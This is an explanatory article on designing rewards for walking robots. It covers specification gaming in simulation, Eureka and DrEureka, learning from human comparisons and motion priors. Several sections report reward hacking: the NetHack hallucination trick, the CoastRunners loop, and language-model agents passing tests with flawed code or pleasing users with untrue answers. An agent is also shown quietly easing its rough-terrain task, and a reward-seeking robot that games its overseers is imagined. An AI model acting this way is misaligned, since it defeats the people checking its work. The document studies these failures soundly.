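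One combination required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time, and the researchers expected to find no way of moving that fit it. In their *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"*, they recall that the simulated robot flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows with its feet in the air. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) adds that the software ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the moment before the flip did not count.

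The search had met the researchers' specification. They used foot contact to measure how much a gait relied on each leg, and assumed that a robot with no foot contact could not be using its legs, but the elbow gait uses the legs without the feet. Lehman and colleagues class it as a valid solution, which is reasonable because a varied map helps a robot keep walking after damage. With one leg missing, the physical robot walked at about 0.21 metres per second using gaits from such maps, compared with 0.04 using a conventional tripod gait. The elbow gait would still be useless on a robot that carries a camera on its back.

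Dharna and colleagues describe a similar result from reinforcement learning. A simulated humanoid normally starts again when its torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for gaits with different amounts of foot contact. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The termination rule had prevented this movement, so an engineer who read only the reward formula would have missed part of what kept earlier humanoids upright.

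Even a reward for reaching a place can leave the robot's posture unspecified. In *Direct then Diffuse* (2021), a simulated two-legged walker received a reward for passing a certain point and sometimes crawled there. The standard version of the task also requires the walker to be standing.

#### Creatures that grew tall and fell over

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together. Lehman and colleagues recount that he selected the creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

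Falling over scored well because the measure was the average speed of the creature's centre. A creature 4 metres tall that topples over moves its centre about 2 metres sideways, which averages 0.2 metres per second over ten seconds. One twice as tall scores twice as much without taking a step. Sims fixed this by letting each creature fall and settle before scoring began.

Krcah later ran into a similar problem when he selected creatures for jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored how high the block that began nearest the ground rose. Some creatures evolved a long pole with a heavy top, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first. This swung the foot high into the air and raised the score almost tenfold without a jump.

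A walking robot can't grow taller, but its body starts above the ground, so it can gain forward motion by falling. The lunge in the room example covers its metre in much the same way that Sims's creatures gained speed.

### When learning stops too early

The half-cheetah is a simulated body with a front leg and a back leg that moves only forward, backward, up and down. *GEP-PG* (2018) gives its reward at each step as:

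r = v − 0.1 × |a|²

Here v is the forward speed and |a|² is the sum of the squares of the six motor commands. An attempt ends only after 1,000 steps, so a half-cheetah that tips over can keep earning reward.

In the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), Irpan shows a simulated robot that learned to run on its back and guesses how this happened. The policy first learned to fall forward because that scored better than standing still. It then learned to push hard enough to turn the fall into a flip, which scored slightly more. Once the robot was regularly landing on its back, learning to move forward from that position was easier than learning to get up and run.

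Running on its back can be a local optimum for the robot. Suppose it moves at 3 metres per second that way and could run at 6 on its feet. Ignoring the motor penalty, it earns 3,000 points per attempt on its back and would earn 6,000 upright. If it spends 50 steps getting up but immediately falls onto its back again, it earns 150 points less than if it had stayed there, and the update makes getting up less likely. If it got up and then ran well, it would earn 5,700, but it has never practised running upright.

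A robot that runs upright also risks falling. *GEP-PG* reports that a half-cheetah may fall if it runs too fast, so the score can drop suddenly near the best solution. This risk is smaller for a robot already on its back.

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) describes similar traps early in training for a set of simulated walking tasks, such as staying at the starting point and slowly diving forward. According to the paper, robots need a great deal of exploration to escape these traps.

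#### Why exploration may be the remedy

In the example, the reward already gives upright running twice as many points as moving upside down, but the algorithm lacks experience of running upright. It could get that experience by trying more varied actions or by starting some attempts with the robot already in motion. The engineer could instead add a penalty for being upside down, but that would be one more weight to tune.

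Another approach, used in *GEP-PG* and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), is to collect varied experience first and train the policy afterwards. The 2026 method stops exploring from any state in which a simulated four-legged "ant" is upside down or its torso is too close to the ground. The ant can't recover from a flip, so further exploration would be wasted. The half-cheetah's task has no such rule, so its training could continue from a flip.

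More exploration is a remedy only when the intended behaviour scores highest, because it can also uncover flaws in the reward. Dharna and colleagues describe a program trained to reach a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. The program learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change appearance at random. When a monster next to the player looked like the Oracle, the software counted the task as complete, so the program appeared to succeed in 40 per cent of attempts. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

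### One reward, different results

Training also depends on the random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices the computer makes. These choices affect the policy's starting parameters and the variations it tries. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the half-cheetah ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the difference between the groups' average learning curves was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though the method was the same.

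That figure probably exaggerates the problem a little, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five and the paper shows only one. But *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already found the same problem with TRPO and another algorithm. It also notes that some published code included a tool for finding the best seed. A researcher who reports only that seed could make an ordinary method look good.

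Differences in the code had an even larger effect. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of TRPO on the half-cheetah, with five runs each and the same network size. The average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. With PPO, a larger network lowered the average from 2,201 to −1,180. The reward formula was the same in all the tests, so no one could have predicted the results from it alone.

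These figures compare only scores. Two half-cheetahs with the same score may move differently, and one with a low score may just need more training. The experiments do show that a single run is poor evidence of what a reward will produce. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Later training with thousands of simulated robots seems to depend less on luck, at least for the type of gait. ANYmal always learned to trot, probably partly because each update compared so many attempts, but the details of its gait were less reliable.

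### Steering towards one of several gaits

Sometimes the intended gait and a useless one earn about the same reward. More exploration can't fix this, because the reward gives the algorithm no basis for choosing between them. *MPC-Injection* (Xing, Ree and Plancher, 2026) changed the experience the policy learned from and kept the reward the same.

They began with a simulated two-legged walker and this reward:

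r = (5 × s + 1) / 6

Here, s is the walker's speed divided by the commanded speed, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The walker earns the maximum of 1 whenever it reaches the commanded speed, whether it walks or slides. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it dragged the top of its torso along the ground.

The researchers trained the four-legged Unitree Go2 with two reward terms, one for matching the commanded velocity and one for moving in the commanded direction. At a command of 0.5 metres per second, a robot that follows the command perfectly earns 2.25 points per step, while one that stands still earns 0.55. Neither term measured how the legs moved, and the Go2 learned to move by vibrating its legs, with irregular footsteps, much as the A1 had tapped its feet when its reward had no energy term.

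#### How the injected experience works

The method needs a learning algorithm that stores and reuses past experience, such as soft actor-critic, and a model-predictive controller that already produces the desired gait in the simulator. The researchers recorded this controller's movements before training. During training, the software added one time step from the recording to the stored experience for every three of the robot's own. It scored the added time steps with the robot's ordinary reward.

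The critic learns from the recordings what happens in the postures of an upright walk or a trot. The algorithm then trains the policy to choose high-scoring commands in those postures, which can differ from the controller's commands. As the policy gets better in these postures, the robot reaches them more often in its own attempts. Ordinary learning can then improve a gait that the robot might never have tried without the recordings.

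| Task | Ordinary learning | With 25% injected experience | Does the reward favour the intended movement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker moves forward | Drags its torso | Walks upright | No, the returns are similar |
| Go2 moves forward | Vibrates its legs | Trots | No, the returns are similar |
| Go2 does a barrel roll | Does not complete it | Completes it | Yes |

The upright walk appeared in all five runs with each of two learning algorithms, and the Go2 trotted in all five of its runs. When the researchers replaced the recordings of a trot with recordings of a bound, the Go2 learned to bound under the same reward. The barrel roll is different because its reward includes points for turning and for success, so ordinary learning had failed to find a better solution. The same method can therefore select between gaits that earn equal reward or help with exploration.

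When injected experience made up half or more of the stored steps, the walker did not learn a regular gait. Xing and colleagues attribute this to too many updates for situations the policy could not yet reach by itself.

The researchers also trained a Go2 with a conventional reward of 21 terms. In simulation at 0.5 metres per second, its typical speed error was 0.091 metres per second, compared with 0.067 for the robot trained with two terms and injected experience. On the physical Go2, both had a stable gait, although the one trained with 21 terms put its feet down harder. The researchers judged these gaits by eye, so the hardware test doesn't show which was more accurate or reliable.

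The shorter reward still leaves design work, because the controller has its own formula, with terms for body height, tilt, foot movement and torque, among other things. The researchers set it up in less than half a day per experiment, partly because they used existing software. They expect the recordings to have less influence in long training runs, and found that mixing recordings made at very different speeds did not always preserve a clear gait.

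### When the surroundings decide

An engineer can also lower the reward for a useless gait by changing the terrain. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), Heess and colleagues trained simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, on courses with obstacles such as hurdles, gaps and walls. The reward was mainly for forward speed, with small penalties for effort and for straying from the middle of the course. The humanoid also received an alive bonus.

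The simulated robots learned to run, jump, crouch and turn where the course required it, although the reward had no terms for these movements. They took less time to learn to clear hurdles when the hurdles gradually got higher. Training on hurdles also tended to help the robots cope with unfamiliar changes, such as different friction or a slope.

In the room example, at 1 point per metre, a robot that shuffles across a flat floor earns 5 points, the same as one that lifts its feet. If the engineer puts a low bar across the room after 2 metres, the shuffling robot stops there with 2 points, while the one that steps over it still earns 5. Lifting the feet now scores higher, with no change to the formula. A very low bar also helps an untrained robot, which may get over it by accident and learn from that success.

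Obstacles affect only the movements needed to get past them. The humanoid's arms mattered little for getting past the hurdles, and in the published videos it runs with its arms flailing. Training on bumpy ground also helped the A1, since the same reward produced unstable gaits on flat ground.

Simulated robots can also exploit errors in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots, made of small cells, that Cheney and colleagues evolved in simulation to move across the ground. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With longer time steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them back up. The robots used these pushes to vibrate across the floor. The researchers had to correct the simulator because this force would not exist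 in the real world.

A loophole can also come from the combination of the reward and the environment. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. A program trained on the game's score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there hitting them and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, without finishing the race. If the targets had not reappeared, or the lagoon had not been there, the same reward might have produced a boat that raced. Dharna and colleagues therefore advise designers to judge a reward together with the whole environment.

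### Does a policy want its reward?

A reward greatly limits how a robot moves but does not fully determine it, since the same formula can produce a trot or vibrating legs. The Go2 earned far less for standing still than for moving, and it followed the speed command with both gaits.

Whether a trained policy comes to pursue reward as its goal is a separate question. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it need not, because an update strengthens whatever computations led to the reward and does not make the policy want more reward.

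Turner imagines a robot that people train by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While it does this, its network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm, so the updates strengthen computations such as grabbing rubbish when it comes into view. The robot might later learn what the button does. If it then pressed the button itself, the update would make it more likely to do so again. But Turner sees no reason why it would press the button the first time, because its training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not about reward.

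On this view, a designer should ask which computations a reward will strengthen during training. The half-cheetah's updates strengthened falling, flipping and moving on its back because it did these things before it received reward. It never tried running upright, so the updates could not strengthen that.

#### The case for the opposite view

Because the update compares attempts, computations that lead to more reward tend to replace those that lead to less. Suppose people reward a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever the floor looks clean. A robot that sometimes pushes rubbish under a rug may get more reward than one that always uses the bin. A robot that predicts what will make people press the button and acts accordingly could get more than either.

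If such a computation appears during training and earns more reward, the update will strengthen it by the mechanism Turner describes. A more capable network that explores more widely is more likely to find it. Part of this process occurred in NetHack, where a stronger search found a way to satisfy the scoring software that weaker searches had missed. This does not show that the program had reward as its goal, because a habit of eating the mould would have scored just as well.

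Turner's side can reply that the network may first develop simpler habits that earn nearly all the available reward. A computation that aims at reward would then have almost no advantage, so the updates would hardly strengthen it. Whether the network develops such a computation or keeps to simpler habits depends on what it can represent, what it tries, and how often its habits fail to earn reward. Turner is right that training on reward does not automatically make reward the network's goal, but the update rule alone does not rule that out.

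#### What a walking robot can tell us

The walking cases can't settle this disagreement, because a typical walking policy doesn't receive reward as an input. If the robot vibrates its legs, people could describe this as a habit that training strengthened or as a successful way to pursue reward, and both descriptions predict the same movements.

A better test would give the policy an input that displays its current reward. During training, the reading would rise only when the robot walked forward. Afterwards, the researchers could put the robot in a room where standing on a marked tile also raised the reading. If the robot stayed on the tile, that would be some evidence that it had learned to seek a high reading. If it walked past, the result would be harder to interpret, because a small network might not have learned what the tile does. Whether a system has learned to seek a high reading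 matters more if it can learn how its training works and make plans based on that.

### The same gap in language-model agents

Dharna and colleagues find that agents built on language models can also score well without doing the task as intended. An agent can write code that passes its tests but has security flaws, or give an answer that pleases the user but isn't true. They argue that a model's broad knowledge of what people want has not removed the problem and can give the model more ways to exploit a flawed score. Their evidence is a collection of cases chosen because they were surprising, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

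## Rewards written by language models or learned from examples and comparisons

Engineers usually write a reward, train a robot on it, watch what the robot does and revise the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their own rewards were suboptimal.

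A language model can do much of the work of designing a reward. Engineers can also train a network to predict which movements people prefer, or to recognise movements that resemble an animal's, and use its output as the reward. Someone still has to decide what good walking is, but they can express that decision as a test score, a choice between two videos or a set of recordings.

### Eureka: a search over reward programs

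Eureka gives GPT-4, a language model from 2023, a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available quantities, such as the body's speed and the joint angles. It does not include any existing reward. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each and grades the policies with a separate task score. It then gives GPT-4 the best reward, with statistics from that training run, and asks for 16 improved versions. A search runs for five rounds, so it tries 80 rewards. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task.

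Some of the programs crash, which is one reason for asking for 16. If each had a 70 per cent chance of crashing, all 16 would crash about once in 300 rounds. In practice, the first round produced at least one working program for every task.

The statistics list the value of each reward term and the task score at several points in training. They can show, for example, that one term never improved or that another outweighed all the rest. When GPT-4 received only the task score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. Revising rewards also worked better than generating more of them at once, as two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32.

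One published example, in which a robot hand must turn an object, includes both a good revision and a bad one. The first program rewarded distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by staying away. One revision fixed this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows. Another added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 0.5 radians per second, but under the printed formula the penalty falls from 0.12 at 0.6 radians per second to almost nothing at 2, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object faster. The search removes such a mistake only if the mistake lowers the task score.

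#### How the rewards compared with human ones

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged and two-legged ones. Twenty of the tasks were for a pair of robot hands. According to the paper's summary, Eureka outperformed expert human rewards on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. In the detailed results, it matched or beat the human rewards on 15 of the 20 hand tasks and all nine other tasks. Those 24 tasks are 83 per cent of the 29, so the summary's figure seems to include ties.

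The comparison was unfair to both sides. The researchers kept training settings that other people had tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose its rewards using the same task score as the final comparison, and few engineers have time to run training with 80 versions of a reward and compare the results on that score.

Many of the winning rewards had little in common with the human ones. When the researchers started the search from a human reward instead of from scratch, the result beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. They suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but worse at combining them into a formula.

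The task scores came from the benchmarks, so people had already decided what counted as success. Like a reward, a task score can leave out things that people care about. In another experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The researchers then showed 20 people videos of this humanoid and of one trained with the best automatically generated reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, although it ran slightly slower. Its gait looked safer and more stable, qualities that a score for speed alone would not measure.

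### DrEureka: the same search for a physical robot

Eureka's task score comes from the simulator, where a robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors, so the search tends to favour rewards that don't penalise this. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method for physical robots by adding a safety instruction to the prompt and having GPT-4 choose how much to vary the simulated physics.

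They trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 to run forward at 2 metres per second. The safety instruction asked for a steady body about 0.34 metres above the ground, a level posture, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4's final reward multiplies five factors:

r = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|h − 0.34|) × exp(−5e) × L × exp(−0.1d)

Here v is the forward speed, h the height of the body, e a measure of tilt that roughly equals the angle in radians, and d the size of the change in the robot's commands since the previous step. L is 1 if all the joints are within their limits and 0 if any is not. Leaving out the last factor, and with the body at the target height, the robot earns:

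| Behaviour | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Stands still, level | 0.14 |
| Runs at 1 m/s, level | 0.37 |
| Runs at 2 m/s, level | 1.00 |
| Runs at 2 m/s, tilted by 0.2 radians | 0.37 |
| Runs at 2 m/s with one joint past its limit | 0 |

Because the factors multiply, the robot cannot make up for a joint past its limit by running at the right speed. The reward is also never negative, so the robot has no incentive to fall early.

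All five factors match something in the prompt. GPT-4 chose the formulas and constants, but people had already listed what mattered. The score that picked the winning reward measured only speed, using the same exponential formula as ANYmal's speed term. A reward without safety factors could therefore have won the search, so only the instruction kept those factors in the reward.

#### Choosing the simulated physics

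As in ANYmal's training, the simulator varied quantities such as friction and mass. Too little variation may cause the policy to fail on the robot, and too much may prevent it from ever learning.

DrEureka first changes one simulator setting at a time and records the values at which an initial policy still meets a success criterion. For the Go1, these values ranged from 0 to 10 for the friction coefficient and from −5 to 5 kilograms for added mass. GPT-4 then chooses narrower ranges within these limits. In one example, it chose friction from 0.5 to 5, to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt, and added mass from −2 to 2 kilograms. GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers trained policies on each and tested them all on a 5-metre track in the laboratory.

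| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | Not varied | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Not varied | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Full ranges from the test | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

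The robot could not walk without the safety instruction and ran at 1.21 metres per second with it. With the same human-chosen physics ranges, GPT-4's reward and the human-written one gave almost the same speed, 1.35 and 1.32 metres per second, so DrEureka's lead over the human design came mostly from its physics ranges rather than its reward. The policy trained with the human-written reward also had a harder task, because it learned to follow a range of speeds and DrEureka's learned only one.

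Without the results of the simulator test, 15 of GPT-4's 16 sets of ranges led to jerky, dangerous movements that often triggered the robot's motor protection. The average of 16 policies is a better guide than the best of 16, because the researchers found the best one only by running them all on the robot. They list having no way to choose a policy in advance as a limitation.

#### Walking on a ball

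The researchers also had the Go1 balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no existing reward. People still helped with the reward formula by instructing GPT-4 in the prompt to keep penalties small and suggesting a scale of about 0.00001 for any term that used torque. The task score was one point for every time step the robot stayed on the ball.

The simulator treated the ball as rigid, although a real one is soft and bouncy. In the laboratory, with a loose strap connecting it to a person, the robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the policy worked for more than four minutes. People chose the task scores, the safety concerns and the list of physical quantities to vary, so when Ma and colleagues describe their method as working without human supervision, this is true of the search but not of these choices. The tests on the robot showed whether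 the choices were good enough.

### An agent that tunes existing terms

GPT-4 wrote code inside a fixed loop. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta let a language model, Anthropic's Claude, run the experiments as well. Claude worked in a programming environment where it could edit files, start and stop training runs, and read the results. A person gave it brief instructions, such as asking it to tune two training methods or look at public code for rough terrain, and Claude decided what to change and which runs to start next.

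The robot was the DHAV1, a simulated four-legged machine with twelve motors. The agent ran more than 70 experiments in 14 batches on four graphics cards. In the early batches, penalties cancelled most of the reward for following commands, and the simulator kept freezing. The agent simulated fewer robots at a time, but this only delayed the freezes. In the sixth batch, it traced the freezes to terrain with boxes and stairs, which it replaced with slopes and bumpy ground. Many runs still froze, and the eleventh batch was the first in which every run finished.

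The agent did not write a reward from scratch. It copied four terms from public code:

- a reward for moving diagonal pairs of legs together
- a penalty for uneven time in the air between feet
- a term for symmetry between the joints
- a term for foot contact when there is no command to move

At first the agent combined these with harsh penalties for body height, tilt and contact forces, and every episode ended with the robot's body on the ground. More moderate penalties and a stronger reward for following commands produced the first good results. Later, the agent raised the height and tilt penalties back to 10, and the robot followed its commands more accurately. By then the reward for following commands was larger and the contact penalty much smaller, so the same weight could stop the robot from learning or improve its walking, depending on the other terms.

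#### When the total reward is misleading

The agent could not rank these runs by total reward, because it kept changing the weights. The study compares them by how far the robot's velocity was from the command:

| Main setting | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking weights 7 and 3.5, gait weight 1 | 168.4 | 0.270 |
| Gait weight reduced to 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| Stronger height and tilt penalties | 153.0 | 0.266 |
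| Stronger penalty for uneven air time | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| Tracking weights raised to 8 and 4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The last run had the highest reward and the largest error. Most of the rise in reward was arithmetic, because the tracking terms make up nearly all of the total and 153.4 × 8/7 is about 175.

The differences in error are small. Khandelwal and Gupta report that the best result recurred five times, although they name only three runs. Two of those have rewards and errors that match to every printed digit, perhaps because they used the same random seed. If so, the repetition shows that the software is consistent but not that 0.263 is reliably better than 0.266.

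The robot trained with the second method, HIM, never advanced through the terrain. It survived by standing still, although the PPO robot learned to walk under the same reward. The agent eventually put most of its effort into PPO.

The person set the goal of walking on rough terrain, but the agent removed the stairs and boxes from the terrain as part of a repair. That may have been the only practical way to continue, but it made the task easier, so part of the improvement over the early runs may come from the easier terrain. A person would have to decide whether walking without stairs still counted as success. The study did not test the result on a physical robot or compare the agent with a human engineer doing the same work. It does show that an agent can do much of the routine tuning, including finding faults outside the reward formula.

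### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise a good movement without being able to write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgements to train simulated robots. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls it a tie or skips the pair. A neural network separate from the policy, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The policy trains on the reward model's output while people continue to compare new clips.

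The reward model gives a number to every time step. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these numbers over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards sum to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first is 0.73. Training minimises the negative log of the probability given to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if they choose the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. In the second case, the update lowers the rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

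People also make mistakes, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. This assumption changes the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps it between 0.05 and 0.95 however far apart the sums are. A single wrong click on an obvious pair then has less influence on the model.

To save people's time, the software trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

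#### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

In the best-known result, Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching them, because there was no other score.

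An engineer can also write a reward for a backflip. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) uses one as a baseline and credits it to Christiano and colleagues. This reward increases with the number of backflips in a given time. Comparisons are most useful when nobody has such a formula or wants to spend time finding one.

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on eight standard robot tasks with known rewards, which they hid from the learning algorithm. With 700 human comparisons, the robots nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. However, each human result came from a single run, while the other results were averages of five.

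Most of the people comparing clips on these tasks were contractors, and the researchers told them what to look for. For a two-legged walker, they were to look first at whether the middle of the body moved to the right, and use height as a tiebreaker. For the four-legged Ant, standing upright came first, then height, then speed. These instructions work much like a reward function in words, but they rank the goals instead of giving each a weight.

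The Ant learned better from people's comparisons than from automatic ones based on the true reward. The researchers attribute this to their instruction that people should prefer an upright robot, which was useful reward shaping. The true reward had a similar bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

#### How a policy can exploit a learned reward

A reward model is reliable only for movements like those in the clips it learned from. Suppose all the early clips show a robot falling or shuffling, and when people compare two clips, they usually choose the one in which the body is higher. The model may learn that height is good in general. The policy could then earn a high predicted reward by jumping on the spot, because people have not yet seen clips of jumping and had the chance to reject them.

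Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. They address this by continuing to ask for comparisons as the policy changes. If the robot in the example started jumping on the spot, people comparing new clips would prefer those without jumping, and the model would learn to give jumping less reward.

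New comparisons can't correct faults that don't show in the video. The standard robot tasks penalise high torques, but the researchers removed this penalty because people can't see torque in a video. A physical robot trained only on such comparisons could overload its motors while looking graceful, so it would need separate torque limits. The contractors also had to judge only what they saw in each short clip, so they could prefer a fast lunge to a slow walk if the clip ended before the robot fell.

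The researchers also kept episodes from ending early, because ending an episode when the robot falls would give the algorithm information about the task even if the reward is hidden.

### A dog's movements as a reward

A recording of an animal captures details that are hard to put into a formula, such as how it swings its legs or shifts its weight. Earlier methods rewarded a simulated character for copying a recording pose by pose. This required a formula for the difference between two poses and, with many recordings, a way to choose which one to copy at each moment.

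Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, trained animated characters with a method called adversarial motion priors. A classifier learns to distinguish recorded movements from the character's own. The character earns a style reward when the classifier rates its movement as similar to the recordings, and a simple task reward for doing what the animator wants, such as walking in a certain direction. It does not have to follow any particular recording.

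Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) applied this to the Unitree A1 in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot, and adapted the dog's movements to the robot's body.

The classifier looks at two consecutive moments of movement, a thirtieth of a second apart. Its training pushes its output D towards 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot. The style reward is:

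r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

A movement that the classifier takes for the dog's, with D = 1, earns 1 point. One that it can't place, with D = 0, earns 0.75, and one that it clearly recognises as the robot's, with D = −1, earns nothing. The full reward is:

r = 0.35 × r_task + 0.65 × r_style

The task reward has two terms, for matching the commanded velocity and the commanded turning rate.

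The classifier and the policy train together. At first, the classifier can easily tell the robot's movements from the dog's. As the robot improves, the classifier must rely on subtler differences, so the same movement may receive a lower reward than it did earlier. Training the classifier on the robot's latest movements also makes the style reward harder to exploit, much as Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons. Training used 5,280 simulated robots and took 16 hours on one graphics card.

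#### Comparison with a hand-designed reward

Escontrela and colleagues compared three rewards in simulation. All three rewarded the robot for following commands. One added the dog-based style reward, another added 13 hand-designed terms based on those for ANYmal, and the last added nothing. In the table, "cost" is the cost of transport, so lower is better.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Dog style: speed | Dog style: cost | Hand-designed: speed | Hand-designed: cost | No style: speed | No style: cost |
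|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.41 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.22 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.12 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 5.18 |

With the dog-based reward, the robot used 21 to 32 per cent less energy per metre than with the hand-designed one. It walked slightly slower than commanded, whereas with the hand-designed reward it usually walked slightly faster than commanded.

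The policy trained without a style reward matched the commanded speeds most closely overall, but it did so by vibrating the robot's legs violently. Choosing a policy by speed error alone would therefore have selected one that the researchers considered too dangerous to try on the physical A1.

The results show that a few seconds of recorded dog movement can replace a long list of style terms. The energy saving does not establish that recordings save more than a well-chosen penalty, because none of the 13 hand-designed terms penalised mechanical power directly. Fu and colleagues had already trained an efficient A1 with such a penalty and no recordings, but this comparison did not include their reward.

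The dog recordings did help with changing gait. On the physical A1, a single policy paced when commanded to move at 1 metre per second and switched to a canter at 2. Fu and colleagues' single policy had to copy other policies to learn its fastest gait. The recordings already contained a canter, and training episodes started from recorded poses, so the A1 could practise parts of that gait before it could reach them by itself.

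#### What the classifier cannot judge

With this method, whoever chooses the recordings decides what good movement looks like. The classifier measures how closely the robot's movement resembles the recordings, so if the recorded dog had a limp, the robot would get a higher reward for limping. Escontrela and colleagues checked the result by measuring speed and energy use and by testing the physical A1, which followed a route with sharp turns.

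The classifier receives positions and speeds but not torques, since nobody measured the torque in the dog's legs. People judging video clips lack the same information. A movement that is easy for a dog may strain a robot's motors, and the style reward would not reflect that strain. Engineers also need a suitable animal to record, and Peng and colleagues note that motion data can be scarce for nonhuman characters.
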